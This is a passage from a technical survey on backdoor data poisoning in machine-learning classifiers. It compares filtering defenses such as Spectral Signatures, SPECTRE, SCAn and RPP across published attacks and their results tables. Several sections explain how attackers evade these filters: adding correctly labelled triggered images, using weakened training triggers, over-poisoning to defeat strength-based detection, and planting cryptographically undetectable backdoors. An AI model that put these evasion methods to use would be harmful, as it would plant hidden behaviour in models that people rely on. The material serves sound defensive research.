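The filter may still work when the lemma's condition fails, and a defender can't check whether the condition holds, because computing Δ requires the poison labels. More importantly, the lemma assumes a gap between the two groups and doesn't prove that training will produce one. A backdoor works when triggered inputs land on the target class's side of the decision boundary, where the clean examples of that class already are. A feature extractor that mapped both groups to the same vector would have a perfect backdoor with Δ = 0. Whether ordinary training ever comes close to such a network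 depends on the data and the optimizer, neither of which appears in the lemma.

Tran and colleagues suggested that anyone designing an undetectable attack would have to rule out spectral signatures or argue that training never creates them. This requirement is too strong, because an attacker only needs one dataset on which the backdoor works and the gap between clean and poisoned examples is small.

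### When a trigger is also a natural feature

The lemma uses ideas from robust statistics, where a guarantee usually depends on knowing something about the clean distribution, such as how quickly its tails fall off. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) points out that nobody has a comparable description of natural images, and argues that without one, a trigger is indistinguishable from a feature that was already in the data.

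Their main example is a hat. They pasted generated pictures of hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images. The labels stayed correct, and a cat in a hat could plausibly appear in a photo collection. Models trained on this data tended to classify other pictures as cats when a hat appeared in them.

Now suppose a second dataset is identical to this one, but cat owners took the photographs and no attacker was involved. An algorithm that receives only the dataset must return the same answer in both cases, so it either misses the attack in the first or reports a nonexistent one in the second. This argument is hard to dispute, though Khaddaj and colleagues make it through examples and do not state it as a theorem.

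In the paper's other example, the attacker doesn't change the training data. A classifier trained on ordinary ImageNet data will often output "tennis ball" if someone adds a tennis ball to a photograph of something else. The paper also cites earlier work in which deer antlers made CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to output "deer". These examples are weaker, since "tennis ball" is arguably a fair label for a photograph with a tennis ball in it. The hat example is more troubling because a hat is irrelevant to whether the animal wearing it is a cat.

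The argument rules out a detector that works on every possible dataset without outside information. Most defenders have some outside information. They may have a small set of trusted images, as SCAn requires, or know which contractor supplied which files. A defender might also not care whether an attacker created the association between hats and cats, since a model that relies on it is unreliable either way. But deleting every example with a strong and unusual feature would also remove rare examples that classifiers need to learn rare things.

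Khaddaj and colleagues treat latent separability as one of several possible assumptions, each of which can fail in its own way. An attacker who knows the defense can suppress the separation. Defenses that expect a small or simple trigger can miss one such as a hat. Other defenses assume that poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean data, but clean-label poison can violate this assumption. Certified training methods assume that a model can generalize well from features that appear in more examples than the attacker can alter, which seems unrealistic for real datasets.

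### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues instead propose an assumption about how training examples affect the model, without reference to its representations. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "has cat ears" or "contains a red square", and the feature's support as the set of training examples that have the property.

To measure a feature's strength, they train many models on random subsets of the data. Let g(k) be the average margin on examples with the feature, for models whose training subset included exactly k such examples but not the one being tested. The margin is the model's raw score for the labeled class minus its highest score for any other class. The k-strength of the feature is then

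s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or the amount by which one more example with the feature helps the model on other examples with it. A picture of a rare dog breed should help considerably with other pictures of that breed, whereas one more picture with grass in it should hardly matter. When they put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 images, relabeled them and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data, the margin on the poisoned images rose steadily with the number of poisoned images in the subset. The margin on clean images stayed flat.

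The assumption is that the trigger is stronger than every other feature with equally large support. If there are p poisoned examples and each subset contains a share α of the data, strength is compared at k = αp, and the trigger's must be greater by some margin γ > 0. The justification is that an attack can succeed only if g rises steeply somewhere between 0 and p, since the model does badly on triggered inputs with the attacker's label when trained on no poisoned examples and well when trained on all p. However, the detector measures this rise only at αp, and the steep part may be elsewhere.

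The detector can't compute the trigger's strength directly, because the examples that carry it are unknown. It uses datamodels instead, linear models that predict the margin on one example from the list of training examples in the subset. Their weights form an n × n table in which each entry estimates how much including one training example raises the margin on another. Poisoned examples raise one another's margins, so they form a block of unusually high weights. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that if the trigger is the strongest feature and the datamodels are accurate enough, the set of p examples with the highest total weight, after a correction for each example's average influence, is exactly the poisoned set.

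The requirement that the datamodels be "accurate enough" is demanding. As printed, the condition is γ > 2pC√η·n^(1/4), where η bounds the datamodels' mean squared error and C is an unspecified constant. The proof seems to allow dropping the factor p if γ is measured per example, but for 50,000 images γ must still exceed about 30C√η. γ is small because it concerns the effect of a single training example. If 750 poisoned images raise the margin by 10 in total, each adds only about 0.013 on average, so with C = 1 the datamodels' typical error would have to be below 0.0005. The published check is a plot in which estimated and measured strengths correlate well, which is encouraging but much weaker than the accuracy the theorem requires.

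The working detector is also an approximation, because a defender doesn't know p and finding the best set is NP-hard even when p is known. The detector tries ten set sizes from 10 to 5,120. For each size, it starts from 1,000 random sets and swaps examples in and out as long as the total improves. Examples that often end up in the final sets get high scores, and the defender deletes the top 10%.

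Khaddaj and colleagues tested it on eight attacks against CIFAR-10. They compared it with Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, SPECTRE and ISPL, a filter based on the assumption that poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean ones. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, after filtering and retraining. Poison rates are shares of the whole dataset. They reported no SPECTRE results for two of the attacks.

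| Attack | No filter | Activation Clustering | Spectral Signatures | SPECTRE | ISPL | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, trigger A, 1.5% | 87.9 | 88.3 | 73.8 | 87.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Dirty-label, trigger A, 5% | 96.4 | 96.3 | 95.4 | – | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Dirty-label, trigger B, 1.5% | 50.5 | 51.3 | 10.4 | 55.7 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Dirty-label, trigger B, 5% | 99.2 | 99.0 | 95.9 | – | 0.8 | 2.3 |
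| Clean-label with adversarial noise, 1.5% | 15.7 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 7.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Clean-label with adversarial noise, 5% | 58.6 | 45.4 | 0.7 | 46.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Clean-label, plain, 5% | 26.1 | 23.6 | 9.2 | 18.5 | 9.9 | 3.6 |
| Clean-label, plain, 10% | 50.6 | 44.8 | 24.7 | 44.1 | 26.1 | 3.4 |

The strongest-feature detector brought every attack below 4%. ISPL did slightly better on the first six, so the new assumption helped mainly on the plain clean-label attacks. The three representation-based filters did surprisingly badly against dirty-label attacks that weren't designed to evade detection. This may be partly because 5% of the whole dataset is about a third of the target class. That much poison moves the class mean toward the poisoned group, which makes distance from the mean less reliable for choosing which examples to delete. But this doesn't explain why Spectral Signatures left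 trigger A at 73.8% when only 1.5% of the dataset was poisoned.

The detector requires a lot of compute. Each experiment took 100,000 training runs, which used 16 GPUs for about a day even with a small network and tiny images. Filtering and retraining also reduced accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

One of the eight attacks, in the second row of the table, violated the assumption by accident. Random halves of the data contained about 1,250 poisoned images, and the models learned the backdoor so well from these that one more made no difference, which left the trigger's measured strength close to zero. Khaddaj and colleagues used the true poison labels to compute how well the estimated strengths separated poisoned from clean images, and the AUC was 0.61, not much better than guessing. It rose to 0.99 when they trained on random subsets of 30% instead, and the table's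 result for this attack uses these smaller subsets. A defender without the labels would not have known that anything was wrong, and trying several subset sizes would mean training another 100,000 models for each.

An attacker could aim for such a failure by adding more poison than the backdoor needs, although this also makes the poison easier for a person to notice. They could also use a weak trigger during training, to keep the feature weak, and a stronger one at test time so that the attack can still succeed. Khaddaj and colleagues tested such a trigger, with one of three parts in each training image and all three at test time, and the detector still worked. They did not test adding correctly labeled images from outside the target class that carry the trigger. Such images should make the poisoned examples less helpful to one another. None of the eight attacks was adapted to this detector.

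The assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature has a general defense. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason for a detector to flag the weaker one. This is reasonable as a definition of what to look for, but it does little to help a defender whose filter deletes images of a rare dog breed and leaves a working backdoor in place.

### Undetectable backdoors without poisoned data

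A stronger impossibility result applies to attackers who train the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a client who gives training data to a contractor and receives a finished classifier. It proves that the contractor can plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect, even with full access to the weights and the training data. The proof covers random Fourier features, a method that learns a linear classifier on top of randomly drawn features, and it assumes that a lattice-based problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard to solve. A similar result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer assumes that sparse PCA is hard. The paper also shows how to use digital signatures to add a backdoor to any model. Nobody can find this backdoor by querying the classifier, though someone who inspects its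 code might. In the constructions that withstand full inspection, the contractor runs the agreed algorithm on the client's data and tampers only with the random numbers. Spectral filters fail against these backdoors because the training set contains no poisoned examples to find. A defender who trains the model would also draw the random numbers, so the result doesn't settle whether backdoors planted only through poisoned data can be detected. Goldwasser and colleagues thought they probably could be, but based this on the experimental success of Spectral Signatures, not on a proof. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) implements the sampling procedure without the reduction that links it to the hard problem, and keeps the same threat model.

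### A certificate based on noise

*RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) appears to offer a guarantee for the poison-only case. Its method, randomized probability perturbation, is based on the idea that a trigger dominates a prediction so strongly that random noise barely changes it. The defender trains a preliminary model on the suspect data and makes three noisy copies of each image. The image's score is the largest change in any class probability, averaged over the copies. The defender flags an image if its score is lower than nearly all the scores in a clean calibration set, which had 100 images in the main experiments.

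The filter doesn't use latent representations, so it doesn't depend on the latent separability assumption. It depends instead on poisoned and clean images differing in how stable the model's output is. In principle it could find poison that is mixed in with the clean examples in latent space, but it could also miss poison that forms an obvious cluster there if noise easily disrupts the trigger.

The certificate states that RPP is guaranteed to detect a poisoned image if the trigger changes the image by at least

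‖δ‖ ≥ s(Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q))

Here δ is the trigger, s is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the probability that the model gives the target class on the triggered image, and ζ is an upper bound on that image's score. q is an upper bound on the probability that the untriggered image, with noise added, receives the target label. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

The published proof doesn't establish this. It assumes that the score is at most ζ and deduces that the trigger must be large, but proving the theorem requires the converse, that a large trigger produces a low score. For example, if the model recognizes a large trigger only when every pixel is exactly right, noise will destroy the prediction, the score will be high and RPP will keep the image. If anything, the argument helps the attacker, because when ζ is the detection threshold, it implies that RPP can't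 flag a trigger smaller than the bound. The calculation also takes the trigger as an input, so a real defender couldn't carry it out.

A separate theorem limits the expected sacrifice rate, which is the share of clean images that RPP flags by mistake. With the settings in the main experiments, this rate should be at most about 6%. On CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues measured 5.9% to 29.6%, depending on how unequal the class sizes were. An unlucky calibration set cannot account for the higher figures, because the predicted standard deviation between calibration sets is only 2.3 percentage points. The theorem assumes that the calibration images come from the same distribution as the clean training images, and this assumption seems to have failed. When the calibration set had the same class balance as the training data, the rate was between 3.0% and 12.4%.

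RPP's experimental results are better than its certificate. On CIFAR-10 with equal class sizes, it removed between 89.0% and 98.8% of the poison in ten different attacks. When one class had 200 times as many images as each of the others, it removed between 41.5% and 83.3%. Lin and colleagues also tested two attackers who knew the method. One made the trigger smaller than the certificate was meant to cover and compensated by poisoning 10% of the data. RPP still removed 99.7% of the poison with equal class sizes and 46.5% with the most unequal ones. The other attacker left the correct labels on a fifth of the triggered images and added noise to them, and RPP removed 90.0% and 59.7% of the poison in the same two settings. These results support the intuition about stability for the attacks tested, but they aren't a guarantee.

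### The missing theorem

These results neither guarantee that filters work against an attacker who can only poison the data nor show that they must fail. A defender would want a theorem that uses the attack success rate to derive a minimum distance between poisoned and clean representations. No such theorem can hold for every network, because a network that maps both groups to the same vector has a perfect backdoor. The theorem would therefore have to describe what ordinary training does on any dataset the attacker might choose.

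The attacker can influence every quantity in the spectral lemma. Using fewer poisoned examples raises the distance the lemma requires. A fainter trigger, or triggered examples with correct labels, may reduce the actual distance, and drawing the poisoned images from many classes may spread them out. Each of these changes could also weaken the backdoor. Only experiments on trained networks can show whether the separation disappears before the backdoor does.

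## Experiments with attacks that ignore the filter

Without a theorem, the case for the separability assumption rests on experiments. In the earliest ones, the attackers had no reason to care how the network represented their images. They wanted triggered inputs to receive the target label, and some also wanted the poisoned images to look normal to a person. If poisoned images separate from clean ones in many such attacks, separation is a common side effect of ordinary training on poisoned data. These experiments can't show that separation is unavoidable, because none of the attackers tried to avoid it.

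### Small marks on CIFAR-10

In each attack, Tran and colleagues took images from one CIFAR-10 class, put a small mark on them, relabeled them as another class and added them to the training set. The mark was a single pixel, an X shape or an L shape. They used eight pairs of source and target classes, four chosen by hand and four at random, and added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a target class of about 5,000. After training a residual network, they measured attack success on 1,000 marked test images from the source class.

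The poison showed up even more clearly in the singular values of the cat class than in those of the bird class. Adding marked cars raised the largest singular value by 85%, from 1,017 to 1,884, and the second largest by only 16%, from 892 to 1,031.

One pass of the filter removed every poisoned image in 20 of the 36 runs and all but one in another seven. The worst run left 57 of 250, and the next worst left 24. After retraining, attack success was never more than 1.5 percentage points above the rate for a network trained on clean data, so by this measure the filter disabled every backdoor.

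The filter missed more poisoned images when the backdoor was weak. Among the runs with 250 poisoned images, it left at most one in each of the twelve runs where the backdoor worked more than 95% of the time. It left 57, 24, 14, 10, 7 and 1 in the six runs where the backdoor worked less than 90% of the time. Tran and colleagues also trained 18 VGG networks, an older architecture, with 500 poisoned images each. The filter left 23, 12 and 9 of these images in the runs with the three weakest backdoors, and at most two in each of the others. This fits the intuition that a trigger separates poisoned images from clean ones because the network responds to it strongly. It also suggests that an attacker willing to accept a less reliable backdoor might get more poison past the filter, although in these runs too little poison remained to matter.

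The runs that left 57 and 24 images appear to be the two hand-made attacks that alter a single pixel, since Tran and colleagues mention that 250 images weren't quite enough to establish those backdoors. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) says that poisoned and clean representations do not separate well under the single-pixel attack on CIFAR-10. But SPECTRE found nearly all the single-pixel poison in tests by Hayase and colleagues, so the two kinds of representation did differ, probably along a direction in which the class varies little.

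Tran and colleagues used the merged "pets" class to test whether variety in the target class could hide the poison, and the filter removed all of it. They also tried the reverse, labeling marked images of cats and dogs as cars so that the poison was the more varied group. The filter then left between zero and six poisoned images. Retraining reduced attack success to 0.3% or less in both tests.

These attacks should have been easy to detect in one respect. All the poisoned images in a run carried the same trigger, and outside the pets experiment they all came from the same class. This similarity in both trigger and content should help them form a compact group.

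### Digits, road signs and film reviews

Chen and colleagues tested Activation Clustering on larger shares of poisoned data. On MNIST, its accuracy was near perfect with 10% of each class poisoned and hardly changed at 15% or 33%. On road signs poisoned with the sticker attack, the clusters separated poisoned from clean examples perfectly at 15% and 33%. The researchers could not test smaller shares on the road signs because the backdoor didn't work when 10% or less of the target class was poisoned.

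They also ran an early test on text, adding the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, labeling those reviews negative and training a small classifier. With 10% of the negative class poisoned, the clustering again made no errors. The signature is a nonsense word that occurs nowhere else, so this was probably about the easiest kind of text poisoning to detect.

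The tests with mixed classes are more informative. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with marked images of 4, 5 and 6. K-means separated poisoned from clean images with 99.9% accuracy, although it could have separated the 7s from the 9s instead. They argue that the network had to learn to tell a 4 from a 7, but not a 7 from a 9. On this account, training shrinks the harmless differences within a class and preserves those that distinguish poisoned images from clean ones. The explanation depends on the poison coming from other classes, which isn't true of clean-label poison.

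Their retraining test for judging a cluster also worked well. For each excluded cluster, they divided the number of examples that the new network assigned to the original label by the number it assigned to the most common other class. Across ten poisoned classes, this ratio was at most 0.13 for the poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clusters from unpoisoned versions of the same classes, so their default threshold of 1 separated the two groups by a wide margin.

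Correcting the labels of the poisoned digits and continuing training repaired the network. On data with 33% poison, this reduced the error rate for each digit from between 31% and 35% to at most 1.6%. The repair took 14 passes over the relabeled images, while training from scratch took 80 passes over the full dataset.

### Six attacks and four filters

The comparison by Qi and colleagues is a harder test, because each attack used only 150 poisoned images, or about 3% of a CIFAR-10 class. The six attacks also had more varied triggers. BadNet stamps a small patch on each image, while Blend mixes a faint picture into the whole image at 20% opacity. Dynamic and ISSBA each give every image its own trigger. The other two are a clean-label attack and TaCT, which also used 150 additional triggered images that kept their correct labels.

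The table gives the silhouette score for each attack and the percentage of the poison that each filter removed. All figures are averages over three runs.

| Attack | Silhouette score | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 0.47 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 |
| Dynamic | 0.44 | 87.8 | 30.6 | 62.9 | 99.8 |
| Clean-label | 0.40 | 94.4 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100.0 |
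| ISSBA | 0.39 | 63.5 | 0.0 | 91.8 | 100.0 |
| TaCT | 0.29 | 62.9 | 33.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Blend | 0.26 | 53.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 96.4 |

These experiments are the best evidence for the assumption. The clean and poisoned groups were distinct in all six attacks, and SPECTRE removed at least 96.4% of the poison while deleting only 0.2% of the clean images. By contrast, the silhouette scores were about 0.1 for the adaptive attacks that Qi and colleagues designed. Qi and colleagues also plotted the representations for three more attacks, whose triggers were a simulated reflection, a slight warping of the image and a faint wave pattern. The poison was visibly separate in all three, although these attacks needed about 1,000 poisoned images to work.

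The other three filters did much worse on the same attacks. Activation Clustering removed none of the Blend or ISSBA poison, even though ISSBA's silhouette score of 0.39 is well above Blend's. Qi and colleagues set the filter to delete a cluster only if it contained less than 35% of the class. With 3% poison, k-means can easily produce a more even split, in which case the filter deletes nothing.

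Some of the averages probably hide all-or-nothing results. Activation Clustering's 33.3% against the clean-label attack looks like one run in which it found all the poison and two in which it found none. The 62.2% attack success rate after retraining supports this reading, since it is about what one would expect if two of the networks kept a backdoor that worked 93.6% of the time and the third lost it. A defender has only one dataset and would get one of those outcomes, not the average.

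The silhouette score did not reliably predict which attacks a filter would stop. Dynamic had the second-highest score, but it still worked at least 46% of the time after three of the four filters. TaCT had the second-lowest score, yet SCAn and SPECTRE found all of its poison. Unlike those two filters, the score doesn't account for how much clean examples vary in each direction.

Qi and colleagues trained networks with and without data augmentation, such as random flips and crops, and the table reports whichever version gave the better defense. This choice favors the filters, because a real defender couldn't make it without the poison labels.

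SPECTRE's near-perfect record also doesn't hold for every attack that ignored the filter. In an appendix, Qi and colleagues tested M-Way, an attack that uses several separate pixels as triggers and was developed for federated learning. SPECTRE removed 64% of M-Way's poison, SCAn 55.3%, Spectral Signatures 33.3% and Activation Clustering none.

### Removing poison and disabling the backdoor

M-Way's success rate fell from 87.7% to 4.7% after Spectral Signatures removed only a third of M-Way's poisoned images. The same filter removed 87.8% of Dynamic's poisoned images, but that attack still worked 72.4% of the time. The next table compares all seven attacks after one pass of Spectral Signatures. Each attack began with 150 poisoned images.

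| Attack | Poisoned images left, on average | Attack success before (%) | Attack success after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Way | 100 | 87.7 | 4.7 |
| Blend | 69 | 89.0 | 58.6 |
| TaCT | 56 | 96.5 | 96.4 |
| ISSBA | 55 | 95.3 | 1.1 |
| Dynamic | 18 | 97.5 | 72.4 |
| Clean-label | 8 | 93.6 | 40.8 |
| BadNet | 3 | 99.9 | 1.3 |

Much of this probably reflects how many poisoned images each attack needs. In separate tests where Qi and colleagues started with only 50 poisoned images, TaCT worked 93.9% of the time and Blend 69.7%. A filter that leaves 56 TaCT images therefore does almost nothing to stop the attack. M-Way and ISSBA seem to need more images than the filter left.

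But the filter deletes the poisoned images with the highest scores, and these may contribute most to the backdoor. If so, the remaining M-Way images would produce a weaker backdoor than 100 images drawn at random. Deleting the same number of poisoned images at random and retraining would show which explanation is right.

Dynamic is the most worrying case, because about 18 images were enough to preserve the backdoor. The networks retrained after this filter had an average accuracy of 86.1% on clean images, compared with about 91.5% for the other attacks, so at least one run may have gone badly. But even if the attack succeeded every time in one run, the other two would need an average success rate of 58.6% to produce the reported mean. After SPECTRE, Dynamic had a success rate of 7.7%, but SPECTRE had left about one poisoned image across all three runs, so the 7.7% is probably the baseline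 for a network trained on clean data.

A defender doesn't know which attack is present or how many poisoned images it needs to work, so the only safe target is to remove nearly all of them. Of the four filters, only SPECTRE came close to this against all six standard attacks on CIFAR-10.

Adding more poisoned images usually made them easier to detect. When Qi and colleagues doubled the number to 300, Activation Clustering's elimination rate rose from 0% to 85.3% for Blend and from 33.3% to 100% for the clean-label attack, but stayed at 0% for ISSBA. Spectral Signatures got worse against ISSBA, falling from 63.5% to 19.3%, which is odd because a larger poisoned group should have more influence on the direction of greatest variation. Each figure is based on three runs, so some of the drop may be chance.

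### The same filters on other images

SPECTRE's results also depended on the dataset. Qi and colleagues repeated four of the attacks on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes of very unequal size. SPECTRE removed all of the BadNet poison, which made up 0.5% of the dataset, but none of the poison from Dynamic, TaCT or Blend, which made up 0.3%. The zero elimination rates suggest that SPECTRE picked the wrong class as the target.

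Spectral Signatures removed 70.9% to 100% of the poison in the same four tests, but also 17.8% to 25.2% of the clean images. Because the filter deletes images from each of the 43 classes, it discards about 19% of the data even at a poison rate of 0.3%. In the smaller classes it deletes a large share of the images, so it would remove much of the poison there even if it ranked images poorly.

The results changed again on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. SPECTRE removed all the poison in both attacks that ignored the filter, though against one of them it also deleted 9.9% of the clean images. Activation Clustering and SCAn removed none of the poison. Qi and colleagues report silhouette scores only for CIFAR-10, so the filters could have failed on the other datasets because the poison was less separated from the clean images or because their settings didn't suit the data.

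### Clean-label poison that the filters missed

Filtering failed against an early attack that was designed to deceive people. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) describes how to make poisoned images that have correct labels and no visible trigger. The attacker takes a photograph of, say, a partridge and changes each pixel by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, so that a pretrained network represents the photograph much as it would a unicycle with a small colored patch. The victim then trains a classifier on these images, labeled "partridge", and the classifier learns to associate the patch with partridges even though the patch isn't visible in any of them.

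The experiments used ten random pairs of ImageNet categories, with 100 poisoned images added to 800 clean ones in the target category. On source images with the patch, a clean model was 98.7% accurate and a poisoned one was 43.7% accurate. On images without the patch, the poisoned model was still 98.2% accurate.

Saha and colleagues then used Spectral Signatures to delete 135 of the 900 images in the target category. This gave the defense an advantage, because a defender would not normally know which category to check. The filter found none of the poisoned images in eight of the ten pairs, and found 55 and 8 in the other two.

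They attribute this to a lack of separation, but the results seem too bad for that. If the poison had been thoroughly mixed with the clean images, deleting 135 of 900 would have caught about 15 poisoned images per pair by chance. The filter caught none in eight pairs, so the poisoned images must have had systematically low scores, which means they were bunched near the middle of the class along the direction of greatest variation. They could still have been well separated along another direction, as in Wang and colleagues' counterexample to filtering without whitening. The attack was designed to move the poison toward a different category, which also makes complete overlap unlikely. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* cites very high detection rates for other filters against feature-collision attacks, a closely related family.

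The experiment is also an unusual test of the assumption because the victim retrained only the final layer of a pretrained network. The layers that produced the representations had never learned from the poison, so training could not amplify the trigger in them. When Saha and colleagues built the attack on an earlier layer and let the victim retrain three layers instead of one, accuracy on patched images rose from 50.4% to 64.6%. The attack was weaker but still worked, and they do not report running the filter on that version.

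A recent attack avoids this limitation because the victim trains the whole network from scratch. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) brighten and darken alternate pixels by 10 on the 0-to-255 scale and leave the labels correct. They chose the pattern because neighboring pixels in natural photographs tend to be similar, so a fine checkerboard stands out statistically even when it is hard to see. They needed no training images or model to design it. Twenty poisoned images in CIFAR-10, or 0.4% of the target class, gave an attack success rate of 95.7%. On a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, a stronger pattern and 520 poisoned images gave a rate of 83.8%.

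Spectral Signatures found none of the poison on either dataset, though it deleted 15% of the clean images on CIFAR-10 and 19% on the ImageNet subset. SCAn gave the target class anomaly scores of 0.48 and 0.31, far below its threshold of 7.39. FLARE, a 2025 filter that combines activations from all of a network's layers, also found nothing.

Yang and colleagues tested their own attack and concluded that its poison largely overlaps with the clean images. Their evidence is a plot of the first two principal components, which could miss a difference along a direction with less variance. The ImageNet result gives some reason to suspect such a difference. Deleting images at random at the same rate would have removed about 100 of the 520 poisoned images, but the filter removed none, which again suggests that the poisoned images are concentrated where its scores are low.

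On CIFAR-10, the small number of poisoned images may alone explain the failure. At a poison fraction of 0.4%, the spectral lemma guarantees detection only if the two groups are about 39 standard deviations apart. Qi and colleagues' clean-label attack, whose poisoned images separated clearly, used 150 of them, while this attack needed only 20.

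## Experiments with attackers who know the filter

None of the attackers in those experiments designed their poison to get past a filter. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the poison to evade a particular defense. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) showed that such attacks can get past filters, using models much simpler than neural networks.

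### Outlier filters on simpler models

Koh and colleagues studied an attacker who wanted to raise a classifier's overall error rate, not to plant a backdoor. The attacker could see the clean training data and the test set, knew how the defender would train, and could add poisoned points amounting to 3% of the clean data. The defender ran an outlier filter on the mixture and deleted the most suspicious 5% of each class, which was more points in total than the attacker had added. The defender then trained a linear classifier on the rest.

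The experiments covered five filters. The first measured a point's distance from its class average, and the second measured that distance only along the line between the two class averages. The third measured how badly a model trained on all the data fitted the point, and the fourth measured the distance to the point's fifth-nearest neighbor. The fifth flagged points outside the subspace that held most of the data's variation. This is nearly the opposite of Spectral Signatures, which flags points that lie far out along the direction of greatest variation.

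The attacker didn't know which filter the defender would use, so Koh and colleagues scored each attack by the lowest error it caused against any filter. On emails from Enron, their best attack raised a spam classifier's error rate from 2.9% to 23.7% with about 124 poisoned messages. On film reviews from IMDB, the error rate rose from 11.9% to 29.2%. None of the existing attacks they tested could evade the filters. For example, an earlier version of their best attack, which ignored the filter based on model fit, raised the error rate on the emails to only 10.0%.

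The attacks combined two methods. The first was to place many poisoned points close together, so that each had similar points nearby. This easily misleads a filter that compares a point with its neighbors or with a model fitted to all the data. For the linear classifiers in question, Koh and colleagues proved that two distinct points, one in each class, can have the same effect as any larger set of poison, as long as the region that the filter accepts is convex and stays fixed. The second method was used against filters based on class averages. Because 3% poison hardly changes these filters, the attacker can work out in advance which points they will accept and search among those for the most damaging.

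These results suggest that poison can change a model without looking unusual, but the damage varied greatly between datasets. The error rate rose from 1.3% to about 8% in a test that separated pictures of dogs from pictures of fish, and hardly rose in one that separated the handwritten digits 1 and 7. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang had proved in 2017 that two of the filters limit the possible damage on the digits.

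Koh and colleagues also gave the attacker more direct control than a supplier of images has. The dog and fish pictures were represented as vectors computed by a neural network, and the attacker could choose any vector. When a defender trains a network from scratch, the vectors that the filter examines don't exist until the network has trained on the poisoned data. An attacker who supplies only images therefore has to influence what the network learns.

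### Making the trigger a poor predictor

Qi and colleagues designed two poison-only attacks of this kind, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch. They started from the two intuitions about why poisoned samples separate from clean ones, that the trigger produces an overpowering signal and that the network learns it as a shortcut, and looked for data that would discourage both. Neither attack optimizes images against a particular filter.

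Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch rely mainly on regularization samples, which are training images that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. The attacker puts the trigger on images from every class and relabels only some of them as the target class. Half of the triggered images keep their correct labels in Adaptive-Blend, and two-thirds do in Adaptive-Patch.

Keeping the correct labels on some triggered images should reduce the separation between poisoned and clean images, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the content of a photograph gives its true class a lead of 5 points over the target class. In an ordinary attack, every triggered training image has the target label, so training raises the trigger's contribution to, say, 15 points, and the target class wins comfortably. If half the triggered images keep their correct labels, a contribution of 15 would misclassify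 all of that half. Training should instead settle on a contribution near 5, which leaves the two classes almost tied, so that details of each image decide between them. The trigger then moves the poisoned images a third as far as it does in the ordinary attack.

The shortcut of relying on the trigger alone also stops working, because the attacker relabels only some of the triggered images, chosen at random. To fit them all, the network has to combine the trigger with other features of each image. Qi and colleagues expected the resulting representations to mix the trigger with the image's ordinary content.

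A trigger that leaves the labels almost tied makes a poor backdoor, so the attacker puts a weakened trigger on the training images and uses the full trigger at test time. If the weakened trigger contributes 5 points, a version twice as strong might contribute 10, and the target class would win by 5. Real networks don't add evidence this neatly, but the full trigger should still outweigh anything the regularization samples trained the network to ignore. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* had already used fainter triggers in training, though to keep people from noticing them.

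The attacker also varies the weakened trigger from image to image. Adaptive-Blend mixes a random half of the pieces of a faint picture into each training image, and Adaptive-Patch gives each image one of four small patches. Poisoned images that don't share a single pattern should be less likely to form a compact cluster in latent space. Qi and colleagues based Adaptive-Blend on the Blend attack because Blend had the lowest silhouette score of the six existing attacks they tested.

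### Results on CIFAR-10

Both attacks used 150 mislabeled images, the same number as the existing attacks. Adaptive-Blend added 150 regularization samples and Adaptive-Patch added 300. Accuracy on clean images was 91.6% with Adaptive-Blend and 91.5% with Adaptive-Patch, compared with 92.0% for a network trained without poison. The percentages in the table are averages over three runs. "Poison" refers only to the mislabeled images.

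| Filter | Adaptive-Blend: poison removed | Adaptive-Blend: attack success after retraining | Adaptive-Patch: poison removed | Adaptive-Patch: attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.5 | – | 97.5 |
| Spectral Signatures | 13.3 | 62.0 | 10.0 | 93.1 |
| Activation Clustering | 0.0 | 76.0 | 0.0 | 97.5 |
| SCAn | 0.0 | 78.2 | 0.0 | 97.5 |
| SPECTRE | 6.9 | 69.0 | 0.0 | 94.8 |

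SPECTRE had removed nearly all the poison in each of the six existing attacks, but it removed about ten of the 150 poisoned images in one adaptive attack and none in the other. The silhouette scores for the adaptive attacks were 0.11 and 0.09, less than half the lowest score for an existing attack. Some difference between poisoned and clean images remained, but Qi and colleagues needed the poison labels to find it.

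The filter may not have caused even the small drops in attack success. In other runs of Adaptive-Blend where SPECTRE removed no poison, the success rate after retraining differed from the original by up to 8 percentage points in either direction. The fall from 76.5% to 69.0% is within that range.

Spectral Signatures did better than SPECTRE, although it is older and simpler. It deletes 225 of the roughly 5,100 images in the target class, and deleting that many at random would remove about 4.4% of the poison. Spectral Signatures removed two to three times as much, which suggests that the poisoned images still lay slightly farther out than the clean ones along the direction of greatest variation.

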